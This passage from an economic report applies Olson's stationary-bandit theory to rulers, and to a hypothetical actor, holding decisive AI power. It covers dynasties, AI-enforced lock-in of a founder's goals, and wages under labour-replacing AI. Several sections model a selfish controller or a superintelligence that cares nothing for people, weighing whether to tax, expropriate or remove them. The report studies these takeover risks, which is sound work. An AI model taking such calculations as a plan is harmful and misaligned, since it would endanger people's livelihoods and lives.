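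It is less clear why long reigns would go bad. In 2012, Papaioannou and van Zanden suggested that an ageing ruler has less time left, and so goes back to plundering. They also suggested that he loses touch, because nobody dares to bring him bad news and he stops trusting the people around him. The published version, *The dictator effect* (2014), relies on this second explanation and adds that many years in power change a ruler's personality. Only the first explanation would fit Olson's theory, and age seems too weak a cause. Clague and colleagues point out that even an 80-year-old American man could expect to live for more than five years.

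### Why past tenure is a poor guide to expected tenure

Olson's theory depends on how long a ruler expects to stay in power, which may differ from how long he has already ruled. A dictator in his thirtieth year may know that his generals are plotting against him and expect to lose power soon.

The falling risk of coups doesn't prove that autocrats' horizons lengthen over time, because the weakest rulers lose power first. Suppose half of all new autocrats face a 30% risk of losing power each year and the other half face 5%. The initial average risk is 17.5%. After five years, most of the vulnerable rulers have gone and the average risk among the survivors is about 9.5%, even though no individual ruler has become safer. If each ruler knew from the start which kind he was, his horizon would not lengthen as the years passed. Clague and colleagues tried to correct for this by accounting for how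 long each autocrat ultimately lasted. Tenure still had an effect in the expected direction on five of the six measures, but the effect was statistically significant for only three.

One leader's tenure can also be a misleading measure when a group holds power. Mexican presidents served a single six-year term, but their party governed for decades and could plan for the long term. When Clague and colleagues counted the ruling group's years in power instead, they got broadly similar results. *Property rights in dictatorships* finds that monarchies protect property better than other dictatorships, perhaps because monarchs expect their heirs to rule after them.

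The harder problem is that survival and performance affect each other. *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason* (Treisman 2012) shows that faster growth improves a leader's chances of staying in office, and *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes that coups are less likely when the economy is doing well. Rulers who last will therefore tend to be those whose countries prospered, even if their security in office did nothing to cause the prosperity. This could explain some of the improvement that Clague and colleagues found. It makes the result from Africa and the Near East more striking, because this bias should have made long-serving rulers look better than they were.

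But other biases work in the opposite direction. An insecure ruler who plunders to pay his soldiers may survive, and he then counts as a long-serving ruler with bad policies. A new ruler who takes over in a crisis may get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway, which makes his later years look worse by comparison.

Clague and colleagues tried to separate cause from effect by using an autocrat's age on taking power and how long his predecessor had lasted, since current policies can't have changed either. Together, these explained only 12% of the differences in tenure. With this method, longer tenure still went with significantly lower inflation, but its link to the measure based on bank deposits was now significant in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The other four results were too imprecise to support or contradict the prediction.

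### Did these rulers want revenue?

Olson's predictions also depend on what the ruler wants. The economist Tyler Cowen objects in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution) that Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits who may have been maximising personal power "or perhaps something even more idiosyncratic". He adds that a ruler with a lot at stake may be keener to control people, and may resist reform because a richer and freer society could overthrow him.

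Olson addressed Stalin's rule in his later book *Power and Prosperity*, and saw him as unusually good at collecting revenue. The state owned nearly all capital and set wages, so it could pay very little for ordinary work and much more for extra output. People had to work hard to live decently, and the state put much of what they produced into heavy industry and weapons. On this reading, Stalin wanted power and maximised revenue because power is expensive. The two goals are hard to tell apart as long as the same policies serve both.

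Rulers with larger or longer stakes have not always treated people better. In 1937 and 1938, Stalin's police shot nearly 700,000 people, including many of the army's senior officers and many factory managers. This reduced both output and military strength. It makes more sense as the act of a ruler who feared rivals, which is the usual reason rulers have short horizons. But by then Stalin had no serious challenger left. If he still felt insecure, a ruler who looks secure to outsiders may not take the long view that Olson expected.

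Mao is harder to explain as a collector of revenue. Income per head in China grew by 1.7% a year under him and by 5.9% a year after his death. At the first rate, income rises by about 40% in 20 years, and at the second it more than triples. Some of the later growth was recovery from his policies, and some depended on foreign trade that might not have been open to him. Even so, a ruler who wanted a large tax base would hardly have chosen the Great Leap Forward. This campaign of forced collectivisation and industrialisation led to a famine in which tens of millions of people died, and officials made the famine worse by exaggerating harvests. Better information might have saved many lives, but it would not have changed Mao's goals.

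These two men could be unusual. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken 2005), the source of the growth figures for China, offers a more systematic test. It covers 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, so the timing of their deaths had nothing to do with the economy. If leaders made no difference, growth in the five years after a death should differ from growth in the five years before by no more than it normally fluctuates in that country.

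Economic growth changed detectably after autocrats died, but not after democratic leaders died. Jones and Olken estimate that replacing an autocrat with one who is one standard deviation better raises growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. The changes were largest in autocracies without political parties or a legislature. The sample is small, particularly for democrats, and the estimate depends on assumptions about how similar successive leaders are. If autocrats' successors tend to resemble them, the true effect is larger.

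It clearly mattered which autocrat was in charge, which would hardly be the case if all autocrats were equally secure and equally good at maximising revenue. Olson could reply that new rulers were less secure than the ones they replaced. Growth should then usually have fallen after a long-serving autocrat died, but Jones and Olken found that an outgoing leader's years in office did not predict whether growth would rise or fall. After autocrats' deaths, growth rose by an average of 0.4 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. In Mozambique, income per head shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land. After he died in 1986, his successor turned to free markets and made peace with the insurgents, and growth averaged 2.4%.

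Autocrats may still want revenue but disagree about how to get it. Both Machel and his successor could have believed that their policies would make the country rich. A ruler who is wrong about how to make a country rich may be as bad for its people as one who has the wrong goal.

### Which predictions survive

The best-supported prediction is that a ruler who can no longer tax a place will start to plunder it, although most of the evidence comes from one armed group in one chiefdom. There is also fairly good evidence that rulers provide order when there is more for them to collect. In eastern Congo, even groups that had no affection for the people they ruled did this, but the order extended only to what they could tax. The groups with the weakest local ties left people no better off than they would have been with no ruler.

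The evidence that secure national rulers treat people better is much weaker. Long tenure may make property somewhat safer, probably mostly in the early years. There is no good evidence that it raises growth, and in Africa and the Near East long reigns coincided with slower growth. The tests measure expected tenure so badly that they can't rule out a benefit from long horizons. Any such benefit has been small enough for a ruler's beliefs, mistakes and personal aims to outweigh it.

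Someone with decisive AI power would be more secure than any of these rulers, which ought to make them treat people better if Olson is right about horizons. But no party, legislature or general could restrain them, and Jones and Olken's results suggest that the individual ruler matters most when such restraints are absent.

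## Do heirs and dynasties make rulers care about the long run?

Even a ruler whom nobody can overthrow eventually dies. If he is 70 and has no children, he gains nothing from planting a forest that will be ready to cut in forty years. Olson thought this short horizon helped explain why people in monarchies so often believed that dynasties were good for them.

Olson argues that a king who expects his child to inherit the throne, and cares how the child fares, has reason to plan beyond his own death. He also argues that people are less likely to fight over the throne if everyone already knows who the next ruler will be. He thought such fights were a particular danger under absolute rule, because an absolute ruler can't allow any council strong enough to install a new king, since it could also remove him. Olson concedes that the king's son is almost never the most talented person for the job,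 but a mediocre king whom everyone accepts may do a country less harm than a war.

A ruler's concern for his son affects his plans only if the son is likely to get the throne. Suppose that each year rivals overthrow the ruler with probability c and he dies naturally with probability d. Let h be how much he values leaving the throne to his heir, compared with keeping it himself. It is 0 if he has no heir, and 1 if he cares about his son's income as much as his own and is certain that the son will succeed him. His effective risk of losing the throne's income is then:

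c + d(1 − h)

In the earlier orchard example, the ruler seized the property once his yearly risk passed about 7%. If c and d are both 5%, a ruler with no heir faces a risk of 10% and seizes the orchard. A ruler who is sure his son will succeed him faces a risk of only 5% and leaves it alone. But if the son has just an even chance of inheriting, the risk is 7.5%, so the ruler seizes the orchard even if he is devoted to his son.

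### The danger of naming an heir

The economist Gordon Tullock explained in *Autocracy* (1987) why many dictators still avoid naming a successor. Ambitious people gather around the chosen successor, who gains if the dictator dies early. According to Ricottone's notes on the book, a ruler who has to name someone should pick someone weak. American vice presidents, for example, usually lack the following to organise a coup.

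Leaving the succession open is dangerous too. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, point out that nobles and officials stay loyal to an ageing ruler partly because they expect the regime to keep rewarding them. If they don't know who will succeed him, they may start preparing for a fight over the succession, or stage a coup before it begins.

Tullock's solution was to make the ruler's eldest son his heir. A son is usually decades younger than his father, so he can wait and still expect a long reign, while a brother of about the ruler's age may never get to rule. According to Brownlee's *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2007), Hafez al-Assad of Syria survived a coup attempt by his brother in 1983. But a large age gap does not make every relative patient. In Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang overthrew an uncle eighteen years older.

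A ruler with a suitable son still has to decide how much power to give him. An heir who already has some power can take over more smoothly, as *Last Step to the Throne* explains, but one who has too much may seize the throne while his father is still ruling.

### How kings with clear heirs fared

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some states used primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherited. In others, the elite elected a king, usually from the royal family, or the throne went to the king's next brother before any of his sons. The table counts a king as overthrown if domestic rivals deposed or murdered him, or if he died in a civil war.

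| Succession rule | Monarchs | Overthrown | Average reign | Average age at accession | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 26 | 22 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 30 | 15 years |
| Next brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 35 | 10 years |

Kings whose brothers stood next in line were in at least as much danger as kings with no fixed heir. A clear successor apparently makes a king safer only if the successor is likely to outlive him.

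Strong kings may have found it easier to impose primogeniture, so their strength, rather than the rule, could have kept them safe. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore also compared kings of the same state under different succession rules, and found that the risk of overthrow was about 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. This rules out fixed differences between states as the explanation, but a state could still have adopted primogeniture just as its kings were becoming more powerful. A long reign by the previous king also appears to have protected his successor at least as much as the succession rule did.

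These results support Olson's claim about succession fights. They do not show that kings planned for their sons' reigns, although a king who expected to rule for twenty years instead of ten had more reason to invest for his own sake.

They also measure the safety of kings, not the welfare of their subjects. A later study by Kokkonen and Sundell comes closer to what mattered to ordinary people, because it examines civil war in 28 states over 800 years. Opalo (2020) presents its findings in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*. The study used kings' natural deaths because an approaching civil war does not usually cause them. Such deaths substantially raised the risk of civil war, but much less where the eldest son inherited. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) adds that succession disputes also caused wars between countries.

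Primogeniture had the disadvantage of sometimes putting a child on the throne. The other systems more often produced adult kings ready for battle, according to Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, foreign enemies deposed more kings in states with primogeniture than elsewhere, but in later centuries they deposed fewer. Of the 19 states that had primogeniture throughout their existence, only Mallorca fell to conquest. All 11 states that always used one of the other systems had lost their independence by 1801, nine of them to invaders.

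### Dictators' sons

Modern dictators have rarely had a formal succession rule, but some have passed power to their sons. Brownlee collected data on 258 non-monarchical autocrats since the Second World War who ruled for at least three years. In 22 cases a son could plausibly have taken over.

A son's chances of taking over depended on whether the ruling party predated the ruler. When the ruler came first, the party had never chosen a leader, so its members had no tested way to settle the succession without him. Five of the seven rulers who predated their parties groomed a son, and all five sons took office. When the party came first, sons took over in only three of fifteen cases, and the next leader usually came from the party.

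This fits Tullock's view that elites accept the ruler's son because they fear an open fight for power. It is again evidence about succession fights, and it is indirect because Brownlee studied who took power, not whether the country was more peaceful or richer afterwards.

### Growth under hereditary leaders

The best evidence that dynasties affect how rulers govern comes from Besley and Reynal-Querol's *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* (2017), which assembled data on 2,097 leaders of 197 countries between 1874 and 2004. They counted a leader as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also been head of state, which was true of 6.4% of the leaders.

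In countries where institutions only weakly restrained the leader, income per head grew by an average of 1.92% a year under hereditary leaders and 0.89% under others. Over thirty years, the first rate raises income by 77% and the second by 30%. The difference was still roughly one to two percentage points a year after adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. Leaders' schooling can't explain the faster growth, because these hereditary leaders were less likely than the others to have a college degree. Where institutions strongly restrained the leader, having a hereditary leader made no clear difference to growth.

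Besley and Reynal-Querol warn against reading these as causal effects. Dynasties were more likely to end after a few years of slow growth, so children tended to inherit power when the economy had done well under their parents, and it may have continued to do well anyway. The definition of a hereditary leader is also a poor match for Olson's claim about planning. Hafez al-Assad would count as non-hereditary because he had not inherited power himself, even though he groomed a son to succeed him. The last king of a dynasty still counts as hereditary.

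Their explanation differs from Olson's too. Olson's king invests because his son will collect the taxes. In Besley and Reynal-Querol's model, the ruler governs well because the nobles, officers or party officials who choose the next ruler will otherwise reject his child. Let B be what it is worth to him to see the child succeed, c the cost to him of governing well, and λ the chance that they would choose the child anyway because the child is popular. Governing well raises the child's chance from λ to 1, so he does it only if:

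(1 − λ)B > c

Someone with decisive AI power could make their child the successor without anybody's consent. That makes λ equal to 1, so the left side is zero and the ruler has no reason to govern well for the child's sake, however much he loves the child. The growth figures fit both this model and Olson's explanation. If the model is right, the benefit of dynasties depends on other people being able to refuse the heir, but if Olson's explanation is right, some of the benefit could survive without that ability.

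Olson did not think dynasties had solved the problem of absolute rule. He wrote that there is no historical example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who consistently respected their subjects' property and contracts. One bad heir is enough to break such a line, so people who know that will be cautious about investing even under a good king.

### Rulers who do not die

Advanced AI could make succession unnecessary. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that AI-driven research might stop biological ageing, or let people copy their minds onto computers. It gives the hypothetical example of Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

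Stopping ageing alone would not have kept most past dictators in power for much longer. A comment on the essay *Forever Leaders* puts the average gain at only four years, because dictators usually lose power before they die. A few might still have lasted far longer. According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Bryan Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that an unageing Stalin would still be ruling Russia. Anders Sandberg, a researcher interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, disagrees. We can't use the four-year average to predict how long a controller would last, because it reflects coups and revolts that decisive AI power would defeat.

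An unageing controller would not need an heir to care about the distant future, but might still care little about it. Suppose a ruler cannot be overthrown, has a 2% chance of dying each year and, apart from that risk, values next year's income at 97% of this year's. A permanent income of 1 a year would be worth about 20 to this ruler, or about 33 if there were no risk of death. Even without that risk, the ruler would value income a hundred years away at only about 5% of income today. People may be impatient partly because they know they will die, so an unageing ruler could become more patient than this, but there has never been one to observe.

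Stopping ageing would also undermine Tullock's solution to the problem of dangerous heirs. A son can inherit by waiting only if his father will eventually die. If his father won't, the son is as dangerous as a brother, and the ruler may prefer to give him no power.

A ruler's death has also been one of the few occasions when a bad policy could end without violence, as in Mozambique after Machel and in Spain, which became a democracy after Franco. If a ruler did not age, he would have to change his own mind for a bad policy to end peacefully.

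### Instructions that outlive the ruler

A controller who does die could leave AI systems in charge. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could enforce a set of goals long after the people who chose them were gone. They call a feature of the world locked in when its long-run outcome becomes much more certain.

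Forethought describes how this might work. The founders write a constitution and train an AI to understand it and aim to enforce it. They put that AI in charge of the police and the army, or make sure all military and police robots obey the constitution. They store copies of the AI in several places so that no single accident can destroy it. As the enforcing systems learn and change, the original AI can be reloaded to check whether they still have the same goals. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

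Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. This is an estimate of what is possible, and it assumes that people can give an AI exactly the goals they intend. The institution's safeguards would also preserve any small mistake made at the start.

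An AI executor avoids the problem of an impatient heir if it has no ambitions of its own. But it breaks the link between the ruler's income and the population's welfare, since a dead founder gains nothing from what people produce. How the executor treats people depends on the founder's instructions. An order to keep the workforce healthy would protect most people today, but might protect nobody once people no longer worked.

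A company or party, which has no natural lifespan, could also rule. Dictatorships run by parties are more resilient than those run by soldiers or a single strongman, according to research by Barbara Geddes that *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni 2008) builds on. But a party's decisions are made by its members, who grow old and may care little about what happens after they retire.

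Shareholders in a company have a better reason to look ahead than rulers with heirs do. A shareholder who plans to sell next year still gains from profits expected in thirty years, because those profits raise the price a buyer will pay. The shareholder doesn't need to care about heirs, but does need buyers who trust the company to honour their shares. If nobody could take the company to court, shareholders might have trouble finding such buyers.

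### What an heir inherits

Each of these arrangements could make a ruler care about the estate for longer, but the population benefits only if its people add to the estate's value. A medieval prince inherited land along with the peasants who worked it, and the land was worth little without them. The rancher from the start of this report would take better care of his herd if he meant to leave the ranch to his grandchildren. If he had already replaced the cattle with solar panels, the same plan would give him a reason to invest in better panels.

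A longer horizon can even give a ruler reason to treat people worse. If they produce nothing for the controller, a longer horizon doesn't make them more valuable. Suppose they also occupy land that would otherwise earn the controller 1 a year, and removing them would cost 25 once. The mortal ruler in the earlier example values that land at about 20 and leaves them there. The unageing ruler values it at about 33, so removing them is worth the cost. It would also be worth the cost to a mortal ruler who cared enough about an heir.

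A controller's concern for their heirs could still protect other people if the heirs' lives depended on those people. A controller whose children live in a city has reason to keep its air clean and its diseases under control, which also benefits the neighbours. The children may also want friends and someone to marry. These reasons are weaker if the family can live apart with its own doctors and a few hundred companions, and they apply much more to people nearby than to those on another continent.

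A ruler who thinks far enough ahead may have a selfish reason to make ordinary life good, because most of his descendants will not be rulers. If he and each of his descendants have two children, he will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, or somewhat fewer if cousins marry, and under primogeniture only one of them will get the throne. But he could instead set money aside for the rest. European royal families often gave younger sons land and titles, which provided for the sons without helping the people who lived near them.

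## What is left of the interest when people's work is not needed?

An heir who takes over a country gains from its people only if they produce something he wants. Labour-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that can do people's work more cheaply than they can, would reduce that gain. The worked example of the selfish ruler can show how quickly he would then cut what he provides to them.

### How provision shrinks

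In that example, a ruler who spent G on public goods gave his country a potential output of 40√G. Let h stand for how productive people are compared with then, so that potential output becomes 40h√G. At h = 0.5, for instance, people produce half as much from the same public goods. The ruler's best tax rate is still 50%, because it never depended on how much people could produce. After paying for public goods he keeps:

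10h√G − G

This is largest when G = 25h². National income is then 100h². The ruler collects half of it, spends half of that on public goods and keeps the rest.

| Productivity (h) | Provision (25h²) | What subjects keep (50h²) | Ruler's surplus (25h²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 12.25 | 24.5 | 12.25 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When productivity falls to a tenth of its earlier level, the ruler cuts provision to a hundredth. If he went on spending 25 at h = 0.1, he would collect only 5 in tax. He therefore cuts spending, which makes people even less productive, until the last unit he spends brings in one unit of tax.

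The exact figure depends on the made-up square root. A tenfold fall in productivity would cut provision about 22-fold if output rose with the fourth root of public spending, and 10,000-fold if it rose with the three-quarter power. But provision falls by a larger factor than productivity in all of these versions.

AI could also raise h for a while by giving workers better tools. At h = 1.5 the ruler would spend 56 on public goods, more than twice as much as before. A ruler might therefore become more generous in the early years of AI, but this would be weak evidence of how he would behave once machines could do the work alone.

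Now suppose that AI earns the controller a separate income, A, that doesn't depend on people or on public goods. He keeps A + 10h√G − G. Since A is the same whatever he spends, the best G is still 25h². At h = 0.1, he would spend only 0.25 on public goods, even with an AI income of a million. Being richer doesn't lead a purely selfish ruler to spend more on people, though it would matter if he cared about them.

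This controller has a huge stake in his society's total income, but that stake protects people only to the extent that they produce the income. In the earlier example, rulers who earned a third or more of market income treated everyone well, but only because they paid the same tax rate as everyone else. A controller whose machines earn 99% of total income could tax people at 50% and not tax the machines at all.

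### When people are in the way

So far the ruler's only expense for people has been public goods. But people also use land and energy that machines could use instead. Suppose machines could earn the ruler 4 a year from that land and energy. He then gains by displacing people once his surplus from them, 25h², is below 4, which happens when h falls below 0.4.

At that point people still produce 16 a year. They keep 8 and the public goods cost 4, so only 4 reaches the ruler. He would therefore replace them even with machines that produce much less. The cost of removing people would lower the threshold, but landlords have made a similar calculation and replaced their tenants with sheep.

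A ruler may also stop ruling because it isn't worth the expense, just as hunter-gatherers found captives not worth guarding. To show that hunter-gatherers kept few slaves, Olson cites a large survey of ethnographic accounts, which found slaves very rare in the simplest societies but common in more advanced agricultural ones. In the worked example, if guards and tax collectors cost the ruler 1 a year, he would stop ruling once h fell below 0.2.

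If he then left, his subjects might be better off. A government of their own that taxed only to pay for public goods would leave them 169h², compared with 50h² under the selfish ruler. They would not need to sell anything to the machine economy, because they could still grow food and build houses for one another about as well as their parents did, even if the controller had no use for what they produced.

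All of this requires land and energy. People who can govern themselves can get by without a controller providing for them, but they can't farm land he has covered with solar panels.

### Does patience protect people?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) applies Olson's argument to AI itself. He imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own. No government can punish it, and people have nowhere to flee. Thompson argues that it would still probably act as what he calls a rational autocrat, taxing people instead of taking everything, because people who lose all their zinc have little reason to mine more. The same reasoning applies to a selfish human controller.

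The argument uses four quantities. S is what the AI gets in the first year if it steals everything, and s is what it gets in each later year after doing so. T is what it gets every year if it taxes instead. As in the orchard example, δ is what a unit of income next year is worth now. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), while stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI does at least as well by taxing when:

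δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is the extra amount it could steal this year. The left-hand side is what it would lose next year as a result, discounted because that loss comes later.

Suppose S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1. The condition becomes 9δ ≥ 6, so the AI taxes if δ is at least about 0.67. At δ = 0.97, taxing is worth 133 and stealing 42. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can have backups and no natural lifespan, so most of its existence always lies ahead of it.

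He extends this even to slavery, arguing that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if they raised the total the owner could extract over time, and would avoid torture that reduced output. This argument calls for caution, because Leopold's agents in the Congo found that torture increased the amount of rubber people brought in.

Thompson assumes that S > T > s, so stealing always leaves the AI with less in later years than taxing would. That is reasonable if it needs people to mine the zinc. But if machines can run the mines, s is whatever the machines produce after the AI has seized them. Here is how much patience it takes to protect people as s rises, with S = 10 and T = 4 as before:

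| Yearly yield after seizure (s) | Lowest δ at which taxing is as good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 3.9 | 0.98 |
| 4 or more | none |

If s is at least T, the condition can never hold, however patient the actor is, because S − s is then no larger than S − T, and multiplying it by a δ below 1 makes it smaller still. An owner of the mines would get more every year without the miners, as well as a windfall at the start.

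More patience then only raises the gain from seizing the mines. At s = 5, seizing them is worth 7 more than taxing if the owner's δ is 0.5, and 38 more if it is 0.97.

Patience can also give the owner a reason to remove people, as it did for the unageing ruler in the previous section. Suppose removing them is so expensive that the first year brings a loss, S = −20, with T = 4 and s = 5. Then only a very patient owner, with δ above 0.96, gains by removing them. Olson thought subjects should wish their king a long life, but in this case they should not, because an owner who expects to live longer has more reason to remove them.

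A long horizon also does less good if the ruler can see that people's work is losing value. In an earlier example, a perfectly safe ruler would build a school costing 1 if it raised national income by at least 2.7 ten years later. If the value of people's work fell by 20% a year, he would build it only for a gain of about 25 at today's values, the same gain that a ruler with a 20% yearly risk of losing power would require. He might therefore stop paying for education years before machines could do the jobs that the children were training for.

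### Does comparative advantage keep people useful?

Thompson replies in a footnote that even if an AI is better than people at everything, its time is valuable. Processing power it spends on making zinc cannot be used to design spacecraft, so it may do better to leave the zinc to people and tax them. Economists call this comparative advantage. Someone who is worse at every task can still be worth employing at the task where they are least bad.

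*AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same case by analogy with human workers. A highly skilled person may be better than anyone else on the assembly line, but can't work there and teach at a university at the same time. The essay argues that human-level AI would face similar limits.

How much comparative advantage helps people depends on how scarce the machines are. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make either 10 kilograms of zinc or $50 worth of engineering designs, and a person can make 1 kilogram of zinc. Each kilogram the machine makes costs its owner $5 in lost designs, so an hour of the person's work is worth up to $5. But if the owner can build and run another machine for $1 an hour, that machine makes zinc for 10 cents a kilogram. The person still has a comparative advantage in zinc, but an hour of their work is now worth 10 cents.

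The economist Pascual Restrepo reached a similar result in a 2025 model of an economy where AI can do any task given enough computing power. As *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) summarises it, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replicate people's work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero as computing power grows.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains why even that may understate the problem. He starts from a standard formula for national output:

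Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ

L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b add up to less than 1 because some inputs, such as land, are fixed. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. AI that can do all work amounts to an enormous increase in L.

With illustrative values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, wages would fall by about 60% if AI multiplied the labour supply by ten and nothing else changed. If capital also grew tenfold, wages would fall by only about 21%, and a 26% improvement in technology would offset this fall. Barnett therefore thinks that wages could rise for many years after such AI arrives. But he expects technology to approach physical limits eventually, after which adding more machines would keep pushing wages down.

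In the past, if pay fell below what workers needed to live on, some of them died and labour became scarcer, which pushed wages back up. Machines could keep wages below that level if they needed less energy than a person for the same work. Their demand for land would also raise its price, and so the price of food. In January 2025, Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He makes clear that these are guesses. He is not predicting starvation, since people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. But if a controller owned the machines and ran the state, all three would depend largely on the controller's consent.

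Relying on comparative advantage has a more basic problem. The principle shows that two parties gain by trading instead of each producing everything alone, but it assumes that both keep what they own. A controller can instead take the other party's land and energy and use them to run more machines. If the resources that keep one person alive could run two machines, and the person does a tenth of one machine's work, then trading with that person is better for the controller than ignoring them but worse than replacing them. Carvalho makes the same point, that replacing people could become efficient even where they have a comparative advantage.

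### Refusing to work, or paying to be left alone

People might still have something to bargain with. In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take from people, so it has no reason to spare them for the sake of future taxes. He argues that people could protect themselves by producing only enough to live on. There would then be nothing worth stealing, and an AI that wanted more of something, such as zinc, would have to pay people in advance to produce it.

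Let E be what the AI gains from such a trade, I what it gains by ignoring people and doing something else, and β how much it values later gains. The AI pays in advance if β ≥ I/E. With E = 5 and I = 4, β must be at least 0.8. If it could do almost as well without people, say I = 4.9, β must be at least 0.98. Once it can make zinc just as cheaply itself, E is no greater than I and it never pays. A strike would then fail because the AI would not need people's work, and people would be left with bare subsistence, assuming the AI did not want their land.

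Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, perhaps by polluting. He suggests that people might bribe it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. His suggestion relies on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can resolve such conflicts by bargaining if bargaining is easy enough.

People can pay a ruler to leave them alone only if they have something he wants. In the earlier example, the ruler could earn 4 a year from people's land. If the people need 2 a year to survive, then at h = 0.3 they keep 4.5 after tax, and the ruler's surplus from them is 2.25. If they paid him another 1.75 as a fixed sum, he would do as well by leaving them alone as by taking the land, and they would have 2.75 to live on. Below h = 0.28, they could no longer pay enough and survive. Bribes would therefore protect people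 for a while after h fell below 0.4, but not for long if productivity kept falling.

The bribe also works only if the controller keeps its side of the deal, and nobody can force it to. It could take the payment this year and still take the land next year. And if the controller is truly self-sufficient, as in Thompson's case, it is hard to see what people would pay with.

### An elite that needs nobody

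Carvalho argues that once machines replace workers, experts and soldiers, the elite will no longer gain anything from ordinary people being healthy, skilled or well off. Thompson resists this conclusion.

He compares this elite unfavourably with feudal lords. A lord needed peasants to grow his food, a steward to manage the estate, a clerk to keep the accounts, a blacksmith and many others. This dependence tied him to them by obligations he couldn't easily escape, even though it did not make him kind.

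Carvalho then imagines a wealthy family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners, and the state taxes the company, the wages and the purchases. With advanced AI, the family could convert the factory to make robots that would grow its food and look after its house. Nobody outside the family would earn anything from this, and the state would have no transactions to tax.

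It is hard to believe that a single family could meet all its needs with its own robots. Robots need chips, and Carvalho notes that one company in Taiwan made 92% of the world's most advanced processors. He allows for a less extreme case, in which a small club of owners trades essential resources only among its members. A controller with decisive AI power might own the whole supply chain, in which case it would not need the club either.

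A government could lose interest in its people even without such a withdrawal by the rich, and without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that most governments now depend on citizens for taxes, which gives them a reason to support education and innovation. If AI produced most of the output, and therefore most of the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to invest in people. Voters could still demand schools for as long as their votes counted.

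Carvalho adds that people may become less productive in absolute terms, not just relative to machines. In 2023 the coding system AlphaCode 2 outperformed 85% of participants in programming competitions, up from about half for its predecessor. A student who hears this is less likely to learn to code. Fewer of the next cohort can then beat the same system, so companies use it more, and even fewer students learn. In the worked example, h would fall because of people's own choices, and a ruler who responded by cutting schools would make it fall further.

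There is some evidence that people keep learning a skill after a machine surpasses them. After the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, players studied its moves and changed how they played. But Go players compete with one another for an audience. A student who wants a programming job has less reason to keep practising once an employer can have a machine do the work more cheaply.

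### Work that only people can do

Restrepo's result changes if some essential work stays too hard to automate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, often take machines far more computing power than mathematics does. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* shows that if physical tasks need enough computing power, people can go on doing them for a long time, and labour keeps a positive share of income as the economy grows.

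Even a small share of national income could be worth a lot. If national income rose from 100 to 10,000 and workers earned 5% of it, they would earn 500, five times the whole national income at the start. A selfish ruler would then have more reason than before to keep them healthy and trained.

He would also have more reason to replace them, because he would gain so much by automating the last tasks. People keep the work indefinitely only if machines can never do it or if total computing power stops growing. Otherwise, the high wages are temporary, though they might last for decades.

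*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies two other advantages people may have. They can check what AI systems produce, since somebody has to answer for mistakes, and they can decide what the systems should aim at. The paper calls the second advantage "strictly provisional" because machines may also acquire the understanding of the physical and social world that it depends on. A controller would also have little use for other people's help in setting aims. Checking is a more likely reason to need people, because a controller who doesn't fully trust his AI may want human experts to inspect it, but he would need thousands of them at most.

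Some work is valuable because a person does it. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives entertainment, professional sport and companionship as examples, and compares people with horses, which we still keep for pleasure but in far smaller numbers than before the car. No economic law guarantees that there will be enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that those jobs will pay well.

Human-only work might therefore preserve the ruler's encompassing interest in some people but not in the rest. How much everyone else would benefit depends on whether he could separate the two groups. He can pay for the schooling of a few thousand inspectors and athletes without opening a school for anyone else. But he would find it harder to protect them from an epidemic while letting it spread through the city where they live.

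### Public goods that machines also need

Machines need some public goods too, including a reliable electricity grid, flood defences and protection from thieves. If a controller pays for these to keep the machines running, people may benefit at no extra cost.

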